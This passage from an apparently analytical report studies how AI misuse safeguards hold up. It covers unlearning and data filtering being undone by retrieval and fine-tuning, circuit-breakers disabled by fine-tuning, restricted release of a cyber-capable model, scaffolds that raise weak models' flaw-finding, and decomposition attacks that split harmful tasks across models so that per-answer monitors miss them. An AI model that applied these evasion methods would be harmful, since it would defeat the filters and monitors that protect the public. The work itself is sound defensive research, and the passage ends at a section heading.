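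How much protection this gives depends on what the attacker lacks. The attack took 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, so computing power is hardly an obstacle. *Deep Ignorance* acknowledges that anyone able to run a hundred steps of fine-tuning can almost certainly run thousands. Good data may be harder to get, since WMDP's creators reported spending over $200,000 on their datasets and questions. But an attacker who has the papers does not need to train the model on them if it can read them through a search tool.

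### The same papers as reading matter

For the open-book test, the researchers had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each of 1,000 abstracts from the labelled papers. An expert should be able to answer each question without the abstract, a layperson should not, and anyone should find it easy with the abstract. Each model took the test twice, once with only the questions and once with the matching abstract in its context.

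The filtered models scored close to guessing without the abstracts, but when given them, scored only slightly below the unfiltered model. EleutherAI's summary of *Deep Ignorance* suggests that a model does best when it can combine what it reads with what it already knows.

A filtered model can use a page that a search tool places in its context like any other page, because filtering only controls what training puts into the parameters. The model learns to follow an argument, pick out the relevant sentence and apply it to a question from all the other training text, and no developer would want to remove that ability. The model also hasn't learned to avoid the subject of biological threats, because it saw little about them in training.

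Filtered models with circuit-breaking failed to answer the biology questions even when given the abstract, because circuit-breaking reacts to the subject wherever the text comes from. Circuit-breaking therefore withstands retrieval and complements filtering, which withstands fine-tuning.

An attacker who has downloaded the weights can both fine-tune the model and give it a search tool. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models and then gave them the abstracts, every defence and combination of defences failed. The attack is also easier than either defence suggests, because retrieval supplies the knowledge and the fine-tuning only has to disable the circuit-breaker. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text would probably be enough for that.

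The researchers also tried teaching the models false information instead of leaving them ignorant. They had Claude rewrite the labelled papers to include errors, then mixed the altered papers into the last phase of training. This gave no convincing improvement over filtering, and it often raised the models' scores, possibly because the altered papers still taught them the vocabulary.

### Why perfect forgetting would not help

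A year before these experiments, *UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) argued that no method of removing knowledge can stop a capable model from using it. The argument covers exact unlearning, the ideal case in which the finished model is indistinguishable from one that never saw the unwanted data. A perfectly filtered model meets that standard because it never saw the data.

They separate basic facts, called axioms, from the concepts a model can build out of them, called theorems. In their example, a cat is anything with ears, eyes and a tail, a tiger is a cat that is big and striped, and a zebra is big and striped and gallops. Suppose a developer removes every trace of the tiger concept so that the model cannot reason about tigers. The model still knows what "cat", "big" and "striped" mean, and it needs the last two for zebras. A user can then describe a big striped cat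 in the prompt, give it any name, and ask questions about it. To prevent this, the developer would have to remove "striped" as well, and the model could then no longer reason about zebras.

In their notation, *M* is the original model, *M̂* the model after unlearning, and *X̂* the forbidden material. Ununlearning has succeeded when

*M*(*X̂*) ≈ *M̂*(prompt + *X̂*)

which means that the unlearned model, given a suitable prompt, answers as the original did. The argument rests on in-context learning, the ability of language models to pick up a task or a concept from the prompt alone. The better a model is at this, the less its ignorance protects.

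The open-book test confirms only the easier part of the argument, because the abstracts contained the answers and the models only had to read them. The tiger example requires the model to infer something not stated in any text it has been given, and a weak model may fail at that. Rathi and Radford's filtered models repeated medical terms from a question but almost always used them wrongly, so a model that lacks a field's whole vocabulary may learn less from a retrieved paper. But those models were small, and the strongest models today reason far better. Removing a field's whole vocabulary would also make a model useless to a hospital.

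### Unlearned models with tools

In 2026 researchers began to test this on agents that do their own searching. In *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) made small open-weight models unlearn facts about famous people or the content of the Harry Potter books. They then gave the models web search, Wikipedia and a local database on the forgotten subject. The table gives the scores on the forgotten material, where a higher score means more of it came back. Scores on the two subjects cannot be compared with each other.

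| Model and forgotten subject | Original, no tools | Original, with tools | Unlearned, no tools | Unlearned, with tools | Unlearned and retrained, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B, famous people | 58.2 | 86.7 | 28.3 | 86.0 | 33.8 |
| Qwen-3-4B, famous people | 57.7 | 74.6 | 44.6 | 68.6 | 47.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, famous people | 49.3 | 67.6 | 35.1 | 61.7 | 41.5 |
| Qwen-3-4B, Harry Potter | 37.9 | 43.3 | 9.7 | 29.8 | 15.8 |
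| Qwen-2.5-7B, Harry Potter | 17.7 | 34.9 | 10.0 | 32.9 | 22.4 |

With tools, the unlearned Qwen-3-8B scored within a point of the original. In four of the five rows, the unlearned model with tools beat the original without tools, so for these facts the tools mattered more than the weights.

The last column shows the effect of a remedy. Chen and colleagues trained the unlearned models further in a simulated agent environment, where another language model graded each attempt. A model earned 1 point for refusing, lost half a point for searching for the forgotten fact, even if it found nothing, and lost 2 points for revealing the fact. Other exercises rewarded normal tool use so that the models would not simply stop searching. The training prevented much of the recovery of forgotten facts, and it still worked when the researchers swapped some of the search tools for similar ones. But the attacker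 in these tests chooses only the prompts and the tools. Someone who has downloaded the model can also fine-tune it, and the results give no evidence that the trained refusals would withstand this longer than circuit-breaking does.

A second test found the opposite effect. *Can Agents Truly Forget?* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested two 8-billion-parameter models with a search tool, a stored memory or both. The test used 200 invented authors, ten of whom the models had to forget. Search lowered the average score on the forgotten authors from 29.7 to 12.9, but it also lowered the score on the authors the models were supposed to remember from 34.9 to 17.3, and one of the models often returned no answer at all. The models used the search tool too poorly for these results to show that search is harmless. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the tools could have helped. Its description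 of the data covers all 200 authors, but according to a caption, neither the memory nor the search pages contained the forgotten fact.

Its more useful finding is that how much a model forgot did not predict how much an agent built on it forgot. For Qwen3-8B, the unlearning method that made the model forget the most without tools made it forget the least once it had memory and search. A developer who picks an unlearning method by testing the model without tools may therefore pick the wrong one.

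### How much the retrieved text is worth

A search tool can only retrieve text that exists and that someone can find. *Deep Ignorance* argues in a footnote that a person could search for such information without the model, so the model probably adds little. In the open-book test, the models clearly did nothing that their users could not have done, because the questions were meant to be easy for any layperson with the abstract.

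The test's result is less convincing for an agent that reads hundreds of papers, picks out the few that matter and explains them to someone who could not have followed them alone. The test did not measure those skills, because it gave every model exactly the right abstract. This made finding the text too easy and left very little room for reasoning to improve the scores. It is still unknown whether an ignorant model with a good search tool gives a novice real help, and multiple-choice scores cannot measure that.

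The best evidence on practical ability comes from Wallace and colleagues, who studied how dangerous a skilled attacker with millions of dollars to spend on computing could make OpenAI's larger open-weight model. They trained it to stop refusing, browse the web and solve biology problems. It became very good at answering long written questions about biological threats and beat human experts on one such test. But this did not amount to practical laboratory competence, since the model remained well below experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even after training aimed at that skill. However, the model dates from August 2025, and open-weight models have improved a great deal since.

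Some know-how never appears in published papers, which gives some protection against a model with a search tool, but perhaps less than one would expect. The same model did well on a test of tacit knowledge, the practical tricks that experts usually learn from each other. If a written test covers a trick, somebody has written it down, and a model may find it in a forum or a thesis. Manual skill is different, and none of these tests measured it.

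### Filtering at the search tool

A company that hosts both the model and the search engine can try to block dangerous knowledge by screening every page before the model reads it. It could reuse the filter that cleaned the training data, but the filter's mistakes would matter much more here. A dangerous paper that slips into a training set of 500 million documents has little effect on what the model learns, while one that slips into the search results may contain the whole answer. False alarms would also matter more. Nobody notices a harmless article missing from the training data, but a hospital laboratory would soon notice if its searches on viruses kept coming back empty.

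A filter would have to screen pages by their content, because blocking disreputable websites would not be enough. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) tested models with ordinary safety training and found that they gave the most harmful responses when a retrieved document contained the answer, even if the source was as respectable as Wikipedia. Pages on the same topic without the answer made some models less safe and left others unchanged. Models behaved most safely when the retrieved pages were irrelevant. Removing the pages that contain the answer would therefore help most.

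The user can also avoid the tool by pasting a paper into the prompt, so the provider has to screen prompts as well. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that content filtering is unavoidable for this reason, but expect it to have limits. They reason that whether a text is dangerous depends on what the user already has and will ask next. Decomposition attacks exploit this dependence on context.

Chen and colleagues recommend combining unlearning with access control on the tools. The developer of a downloaded model can't control those tools, so only the owner of the text can still refuse access to it.

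For a hosted model, this can be an advantage. *Deep Ignorance* suggests training a model without the dangerous knowledge, then letting it consult a database of that knowledge only for trusted users. In the hospital, only the laboratory's account would open the virology collection, even though the receptionist's account used the same weights. The database can check and record each request, and the owner can withdraw access in a minute, none of which is possible with knowledge inside a model. The database would still need to identify the person an agent is acting for, as the gateway did for capability profiles. It can also protect only texts that are not already public, and the papers behind the open-book test came from PubMed, a free online index of biomedical research.

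## A frontier model restricted to selected users, and what scaffolds do for weaker models

A company that keeps a model on its own servers can leave dangerous knowledge in the weights and choose who may use the model. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. A restricted release is simpler than a filter because nobody has to judge individual requests. But it covers only one model, and it doesn't stop outsiders from building better scaffolds around the models they already have.

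### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. It gave the model to eleven large organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, to look for flaws in their own software. According to the programme's announcement, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security work.

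By then the model had found thousands of zero-day flaws, which the software's developers don't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old. Another was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. Anthropic expected similar capabilities to spread before long, so it wanted defenders to have a head start.

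According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026), about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by 22 May, and the slow part of the work was now verifying, disclosing and patching them. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organisations.

### How far ahead the model was

AISI tested Mythos Preview on a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". An attack on it takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would occupy a human expert for 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, in 3 of 10 runs, as described in AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It averaged 22 steps, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The network had no active defenders, and setting off alarms cost the model nothing. AISI therefore concluded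 only that it could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it a way in. (AISI has since built harder networks, and by December 2026 two newer OpenAI models had beaten the hardest of them.)

On 30 April, 23 days after the Glasswing announcement, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed the same attack in 2 of 10 runs. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall et al., 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on expert-level tasks and Mythos Preview 68.6%, though AISI's April report had put Mythos Preview at 73%. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) notes that Anthropic had expected a lead of 6 to 18 months.

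This comparison made the two models look closer than they were, because AISI had tested an early version of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version completed the attack in 6 of 10 runs, against 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5. The newer version also completed a second simulated attack that no earlier model had completed. The difference between 6 and 3 is weak evidence by itself with only ten runs per model, but *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, found the same pattern across about fifteen benchmarks. Epoch AI also reports that Glasswing partners had the newer version from the start.

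Most of those benchmarks measure how well a model writes exploits, the programs that take advantage of a flaw. Epoch AI estimates that Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend on this skill (90% interval: 3 to 13 months) and that GPT-5.5 was 2 to 3 months ahead. Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5, its closest rival, was therefore about 4 to 5 months, with a lot of uncertainty.

Mythos Preview's lead in finding flaws is much less clear. Records of serious flaws at 21 notable organisations rose to 262% above their 2025 level in May, but these organisations were also spending far more on looking for them. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited tool for transferring data, had already used several other AI scanners. Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms.

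When OpenAI released GPT-5.5, it put strict safeguards on the public version and gave a more permissive version only to vetted defenders. In May, two companies were therefore restricting access to the capability, each with its own rules about whom to admit, and an attacker needed to get past only one of them.

### The suspension in June

On 9 June Anthropic released two successors built on the same model weights. Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, went to a small number of Glasswing partners. Fable 5 went to the public with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block dangerous cybersecurity requests. The difference in the capabilities available to each group is enforced entirely by the software around the model.

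Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the country, from both models, effective immediately. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* notes that this included the company's own foreign employees. An access boundary can only separate users by attributes the gateway can verify, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone.

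The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had gotten Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that several weaker models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and that every model tested, down to the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but most of these models were publicly available, so others could check it.

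The government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found them extremely strong. Anthropic had also trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also raises more false alarms during ordinary coding and debugging. When the classifier blocks a request, Opus 4.8, one of the models that had found the same flaws, answers instead.

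### Scoring a jailbreak against public alternatives

A jailbreak is a prompting method that gets past a model's safeguards. Amazon's report clearly described one, but the government and Anthropic had no agreed way to rate its severity. In July Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale runs from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Four scores add up to a provisional level, which reviewers may raise but not lower.

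| Part of the score | What makes it higher |
|---|---|
| Capability gain | The jailbreak takes attackers further beyond the tools they already have |
| Breadth | The same technique works for more targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Turning the technique into an attack takes less skill and effort |
| Discoverability | Attackers can find or obtain the technique more easily |

A jailbreak with zero capability gain scores 0 overall, however broad or easy it is. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. A jailbreak that made a model find Log4Shell in December 2021, when no other tool could, would have been severe, but the same jailbreak would score 0 today because every scanner detects the flaw.

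The rule is based on marginal risk. Blocking what a free tool can already do would mainly hinder people who want to find and fix flaws. Similarly, Fable 5's classifiers are supposed to block searches for flaws that other widely available models can't find, and to allow many searches for other flaws.

The hospital technician would probably not benefit from this tolerance. Anthropic blocks security assessments of industrial control systems until it has better ways to recognise legitimate users, and ventilation controllers may well count as such systems.

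With a moving baseline, one careless release also lowers the standard for every developer if they all allow whatever their rivals' models can do. The baseline depends on scaffolds as well as on which models are available. As Riegler and colleagues describe the draft, a jailbreak scores zero when a public tool gets an equivalent result in reasonable time, in an equivalent harness and without extra expert help. A public model may fail in a plain chat window but succeed inside a good scaffold, so someone has to decide which scaffold is a fair comparison.

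The first of two experiments by Riegler and colleagues shows why a measure of harm is needed. Five copies of a small model generated 225 attacks on each of two older models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, asking for things such as explosives instructions and phishing emails. Another AI model judged 40% of the attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 successful. One of the researchers then read those responses and found no usable harmful instructions. The judge had often mistaken a well-structured refusal for compliance. For GPT-4o, the judge's figure was 60.9% and the researcher's was 45.8%. A buyer who rejected every model above 30% on the judge's measure would have treated the two as equally unsafe. The researcher's exact figures depend on one person's reading, but three automated graders with a published rubric also rated GPT-4o much more harmful than Claude Sonnet 4.

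### Handing a cheap model the right piece of code

Riegler and colleagues argue that offensive capability is a property of the model, the scaffold and the testing method together. If so, withholding one model may achieve little, since anyone can build a scaffold around another. How much this weakens the boundary depends on how much a scaffold can improve a public model's performance, and in which parts of an attack.

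Stanislav Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* made a similar argument within days of the Glasswing announcement, that the advantage lies in the system rather than the model. Fort has a commercial interest in this thesis because he is the founder and chief scientist of AISLE, a company whose AI system finds and patches software flaws. But the essay usefully divides security work into separate jobs: choosing where to look in a large codebase, recognising the flaw, sorting real flaws from false alarms, writing the patch and, for an attacker, building the exploit.

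AISLE tested the second of these jobs. Mythos Preview had found and exploited, on its own, a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD. AISLE gave the function containing the flaw to eight inexpensive models. Each model got one request, no tools and some background on where the data came from. All eight found the flaw. The smallest uses 3.6 billion parameters at a time and costs 11 cents per million tokens.

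After publication, a reader reported that one of the models still flagged the flaw in the repaired code. Fort then ran both versions of the code through seven of the models, up to three times each. The last column gives Fort's grades for a subtler task, explaining the 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD.

| Model | Found the flaw in the original | Recognised the repaired code as safe | Grade on the OpenBSD flaw |
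|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | A+ |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | F |
| Codestral 2508 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | D |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | C |
| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | A− |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | B− |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 | B+ |

The models raised a false alarm in 13 of 19 runs on the repaired code. This makes the perfect score on the original code much less impressive, because a model that answers "vulnerable" to everything would also get eight out of eight.

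False alarms matter even more in a whole codebase. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, of which 10 contain a serious flaw, and a model recognises every flaw but also flags 10% of the sound functions. It will produce 10 correct reports and 999 wrong ones, so only about 1% of its reports will be correct. The false-alarm rate may be lower for ordinary functions than for repaired code, which looks a lot like the flawed original. A person or another tool then has to sort the reports. Fort acknowledges this and presents it as a reason to value the surrounding system.

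Fort acknowledges that the prompts sometimes contained hints, such as a suggestion to consider how certain numbers wrap around, and calls the results an upper bound on what the models would achieve in a fully autonomous search. AISLE also asked the models how they might exploit the FreeBSD flaw. They reasoned fluently about it, but none proposed the inventive step in Mythos Preview's exploit. Several suggested other approaches, which AISLE did not test.

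Semgrep, a company that sells code-scanning software, got very different results in a test closer to real work. It gave frontier and open-weight models tools and the files containing the two flaws, with a general instruction to find vulnerabilities. None identified either flaw, and most failed even when Semgrep pointed them to the right function. So much of the success in AISLE's test came from the prompt. This doesn't refute Fort, since a scaffold can also generate good prompts, but it has to do so for thousands of functions without knowing which one contains the flaw.

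AISLE's record with real software is better evidence than the test. AISLE reports that its system, using models from several developers, has found more than 180 externally confirmed flaws in over 30 projects. This shows what experts with a mature scaffold can do, but we can infer little from it about people who have only the cheap model.

### Nine planted flaws

In the second experiment by Riegler and colleagues, the scaffold seems to have a huge effect. They wrote a program of about 550 lines with nine deliberate flaws and searched it with copies of a 1.2-billion-parameter model, small enough to run on a laptop. With the full pipeline, the model found all nine flaws in about four minutes. When the researchers removed the handcrafted parts, it found none by the stricter of two measures.

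The pipeline first scans the source code for text patterns typical of dangerous code, and copies of the model with different roles examine the results. It then fuzzes the program, running it on large numbers of unusual inputs while another tool checks for memory errors. The researchers wrote the starting inputs by hand, and the model produced variations on them.

| Setup | Flaws found |
|---|---|
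| Full pipeline | 9 of 9 |
| Without the handcrafted parts, counting lines of code that the model correctly pointed to | 2 of 9 |
| Without the handcrafted parts, counting crashes that the model's own inputs caused | 0 of 9 |

The handcrafted parts largely contained the answers. Pattern matching and the prepared inputs accounted for seven of the nine flaws, and another component had already found the only flaw credited to the model's reading of the code. The researchers had also improved the pipeline over five versions using these same nine flaws. To catch the last flaw, they added a search for the kind of arithmetic that causes it. An even earlier version got a perfect score by reading the names of the flaws in the program's comments, an error the researchers caught and corrected.

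Riegler and colleagues acknowledge that the 9 of 9 result is nearly built into the pipeline's design. They base their argument on the gap between the two setups, which they attribute to the scaffold. That is fair, but it supports a narrower conclusion than the one about restricted models. The pipeline might have done as well with no language model in it. The experiment shows that conventional security tools, prepared by people who know what is there, can find flaws that a tiny model can't, but not that a scaffold lets a weak model find unknown flaws in unfamiliar software.

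Its warning about measurement is sound. Someone might conclude that a laptop model is dangerously good at hacking after seeing only the 9 of 9, or that it is harmless after seeing only the 0 of 9.

### Letting software design the scaffold

AgentFlow, a system by Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), offers much stronger evidence, because it found flaws that nobody had planted. It searches for an effective scaffold, which is a program that specifies the agents, their prompts and tools, and how they communicate. AgentFlow runs each scaffold against the target software and records results such as which parts of the code the agents reached and which memory errors they caused. It uses this record to work out which part of the scaffold failed, rewrites that part and tries again.

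With Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, AgentFlow found ten zero-day flaws in Google Chrome. Two were critical flaws that could let an attacker escape the browser's sandbox, which is meant to contain malicious web pages. Google confirmed all ten, according to Riegler and colleagues, who also report that the search used 192 graphics processors for seven days, or 32,256 processor-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 to $4 an hour, that would cost roughly $65,000 to $130,000, which a criminal group or a government could easily afford but most individuals could not.

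Other projects reached similar results with less automation. APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026) describes a workflow that reproduced some of the frontier findings and discovered new flaws in widely used software. The workflow worked with Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and the open-weight GLM 5.1. As with Fort's essay, the evidence comes from the person who built the scaffold.

Scaffolds seem to help most with proving that a suspected flaw is real. *Agentic Vulnerability Reasoning on COTS Binaries* (2026) compared general coding agents with a specialised one on commercial software whose source code is not public. The general agents were nearly as good at spotting flaws but had trouble confirming them. With tools for exploring and debugging the software, they became competitive at confirming flaws too. The project found 39 zero-day flaws in Windows and earned $203,000 in rewards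 for them.

The quality of the model still matters. In *SEC-bench Pro* (2026), agents received only the type of flaw and the source files to review. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded often enough for the researchers to analyse how much effort each success took, but the open-weight models had too few confirmed successes for this analysis. Their results are closer to what open-weight models can do without the extensive search for the right scaffold that produced AgentFlow's result.

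### Whether better models need scaffolds less

If scaffolds mattered less as models improved, restricting the best models would become more effective over time, because scaffolding could not make a weaker model match them. If scaffolds mattered more, the restriction would become less effective, and developers would increasingly underestimate their own models.

Starace (2026) examined this question in a controlled comparison, *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*. GAIA is a set of general-assistant tasks that involve browsing, reading files and reasoning in several steps. Five models attempted the same questions in three scaffolds. In the simplest, the model alternated between thinking and acting. The second divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater. In the third, the model wrote a full plan before acting. The table shows the percentage-point difference between each model's scores in its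 best and worst scaffolds.

| Model | Easier tasks | Harder tasks | Harder tasks, counting failed connections as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 | 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

Before the experiment, Starace predicted that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold. Among the Claude models, that was true on the easier tasks, where Opus did well in any scaffold. On the harder tasks, Opus scored 56% in its worst scaffold and 84% in its best, the largest difference of all. This is probably because a scaffold can't add much when the model already solves a task alone or has no chance of solving it. If so, the benefit moves to harder tasks as models improve.

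The effect does not hold for every model, since GPT-5.5's performance hardly depended on the scaffold at either level. The size of the effect for Opus is also uncertain, because a technical fault disrupted many of the Claude runs, and the difference falls to 14 points if those runs count as wrong answers. The simple loop also had somewhat different tools from the other two scaffolds, so the scaffold's structure may not explain the whole gap. None of the tasks involved security.

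The best evidence for security is indirect. Riegler and colleagues cite a ranking of scaffolds on 89 command-line tasks, where the same model's success rate ranged from 20% to 80% depending on the scaffold. *HarnessFlow* (2026) searched for scaffolds automatically and raised average scores on six benchmarks by 10.89 points compared with a plain scaffold. Its method needs an automatic way to grade each attempt. This seriously limits its use for essay writing, but matters less for finding many software flaws, because a crash on a given input shows that the attempt succeeded. Automatic scaffold search may therefore work unusually well for finding flaws.

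AISI uses a simple scaffold and limits each narrower task to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time. It warns that this understates what the models can do. It allows 100 million tokens on the simulated networks, and performance was still rising at that limit. Recent models gained the most from the extra tokens.

A developer's test result is thus a lower bound on what a model can do. Someone with a better scaffold or a larger budget may get more out of it, and the developer can't predict how much more. Riegler and colleagues recognise that this uncertainty is a good reason to restrict access. It is a bigger problem for open-weight models, because the developer can't respond when a better scaffold appears.

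The law does not clearly cover people who build scaffolds. Under guidance on the EU's AI Act, someone who modifies another company's general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties if the change uses more than about a third of the original training compute. A scaffold uses no training compute, so building one does not meet this threshold. Riegler and colleagues want the people who build scaffolds, at least for evaluation or procurement, to assess what the whole system can do. They concede that attackers would ignore such a duty.

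### What the delay was worth

The case for Project Glasswing depends on defenders finding and repairing a useful number of flaws before attackers can find the same ones, not on the capability staying exclusive. The restriction had some success by that measure. A few dozen organisations found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about six weeks. Earlier models could probably have found some of those flaws, and part of the result came from the free credits. But an unrestricted release would have given attackers the same model on the same day.

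The delay was shorter than the 6 to 18 months Anthropic had hoped for. GPT-5.5 came close to the restricted model within weeks, and Anthropic itself offered the public a filtered model of the same class after nine weeks. Riegler and colleagues accept that restrictions gain time, but only against particular exploits for particular products. They argue that the general class of capability has already spread, citing GPT-5.5's test results, AgentFlow and the government's reversal after less than three weeks.

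This reply is stronger for finding flaws than for exploiting them. AgentFlow found flaws, and Epoch AI was least certain of Mythos Preview's advantage in that task. The model was several months ahead in writing exploits, and the test results that made GPT-5.5 look equal came from the early version. The government's reversal is poor evidence that the capability had spread, because it followed new tests of Fable 5's safeguards. The lead in writing exploits matters most for flaws that many people can find but few can turn into a working attack.

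The restriction may also hold back ordinary attackers longer than expert ones. Riegler and colleagues spent months on their pipeline, and a typical criminal could not have built it. They answer that policy mainly targets state-backed groups and organised crime, which can hire experts, and that anyone can use a scaffold once someone publishes it. Both points are right, although a published scaffold tuned to nine known flaws would help attackers little. A scaffold that adapts to new software, as AgentFlow does, is a bigger concern, and strong public models can increasingly write such scaffolds for weaker models.

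Since October, Anthropic has relied less on withholding whole models from the public. Its Cyber Verification Program has three levels of access, and qualifying security professionals get Anthropic's most capable models with less restrictive classifiers. Glasswing members move into one of the levels. The program admits far more defenders than a list of partners could, but it depends more on verifying their identities and ensuring that an agent with a verified account works only for its owner.

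The time gained in April helps the hospital only if the maker of its ventilation controllers, or someone acting for it, used that time to look for flaws. Even then, the technician has to install the patch. Attackers can sometimes work out an exploit by studying a patch, as Anthropic notes when explaining why it blocks automatic exploit writing. Each patch from Glasswing therefore protects organisations that install it promptly but may expose those that don't. Hospitals are often slow to update equipment they can't easily switch off.

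## A harmful task split into harmless requests

A restricted release covers only one model. The models a company sells to everyone can also cause harm, and their main protections are refusal training and filters, which depend mostly on the content of each request. A well-trained model should usually answer a request for one harmless piece of a harmful task, because other people want the same piece for good reasons.

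### A strong model that refuses and a weak one that complies

Many harmful tasks have a difficult but innocent part and an easy but harmful part. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt argued in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024) that an attacker can give the difficult part to a strong model, which has no reason to refuse it, and the harmful part to a weak model with little safety training. Each model may look safe when tested alone, since the strong one never produces anything harmful and the weak one can't do the whole task.

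The paper, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, tested this on models released in 2023 and early 2024. In one experiment, the attacker wanted working code that contained a particular security flaw. The test had 300 cases, made up of 100 programming problems with three possible flaws each. Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's strongest model, succeeded in none because it refused. Meta's open-weight Llama 2 70B succeeded in 2% and failed the rest mostly because it was not good enough at programming. Together, the two models succeeded in 43%. Jones and colleagues also had each model do both parts of the split task by itself, to check whether splitting alone explained the gain. Llama reached 3% and Opus stayed at zero.

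This pair had the largest gain. Mistral 7B, another open-weight model, already managed 24% alone and reached 50% with Opus, while Mixtral 8x7B only went from 25% to 31%. Jones and colleagues acknowledge two limits that make the exact rates not very reliable: GPT-4 judged all the code, and Claude had written the problems.

Those models are now obsolete, but *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in newer ones. The open-weight gpt-oss-120b solved none of a set of hard hacking exercises in a standard scaffold, but solved 37% to 40% when it supervised sub-agents that ran on the stronger GPT-5.2 and were not given the full task.

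A developer who tests a new model by itself can therefore miss much of the risk it adds. The test would have to include the other models an attacker can get, and someone would have to repeat it as those models improve. The attacker reaches something like the join of two capability profiles, but the profiles belong to different companies and no gateway checks both.

### Counting the answers together

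Refusals and filters are designed for an attacker who wants the model to produce a forbidden output. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, describe another kind, the inferential adversary, who wants to work out a forbidden fact and doesn't care whether any single answer looks forbidden. They measure this attacker's success by how much more strongly the attacker believes the correct answer after questioning the model:

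leakage = *p*(after) × log(*p*(after) ÷ *p*(before))

Here *p* is the probability the attacker gives to the correct answer. A rise from 10% to 90% and a rise from 0.1% to 0.9% are both ninefold, but only the first leaves the attacker with a usable answer. Multiplying by the final probability accounts for this difference. With natural logarithms, the leakage is 1.98 in the first case and 0.02 in the second.

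The formula uses the attacker's belief after all the answers, because answers can reveal more together than separately. Suppose a question has four options, A is correct, and the attacker initially gives each option a 25% chance. One answer from the model rules out B and C, which by itself raises the attacker's belief in A to 50%, a leakage of 0.35. Another answer rules out C and D, which by itself also leaks 0.35. Together they leave only A and leak 1.39, twice the sum of the separate leakages. A monitor that scored each answer separately would miss half the leakage, even if every score was right.

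Glukhov and colleagues tested this by having small models question a larger, filtered model about the biology and chemistry questions in the WMDP benchmark. With Mistral 7B as the attacker, average leakage in biology was 0.95 when the questions were split, compared with 0.43 for an established jailbreaking method. Splitting also triggered the filters less often, 0.34 times per attack compared with 1.15. In chemistry, the advantage of splitting with Mistral over the jailbreaking method was too small to rule out chance.

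They then calculated how often a guaranteed defence would have to withhold answers. If each answer leaks at most ε and the answers don't depend on each other, *k* answers leak at most *k*ε. Suppose a provider wants to leak no more than 1 in total to a user who can ask 100 questions. Each answer may then leak 0.01 on average. The proposed defence returns a blank at random, often enough to stay under that limit. If the most revealing answer would leak 0.5, the model can answer such questions only 2% of the time, for innocent users as well as attackers.

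The idea comes from differential privacy, which adds noise to published statistics so that nobody can learn much about any one person. Privacy researchers turned to it after finding that a combination of ordinary details could still identify someone whose name had been removed from a dataset. Glukhov and colleagues prove that any defence with this kind of guarantee makes the model less useful. In practice, a provider also can't read a human attacker's beliefs the way the researchers read their attacker's, which was a language model taking a multiple-choice test.

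### 253 tasks, whole and in pieces

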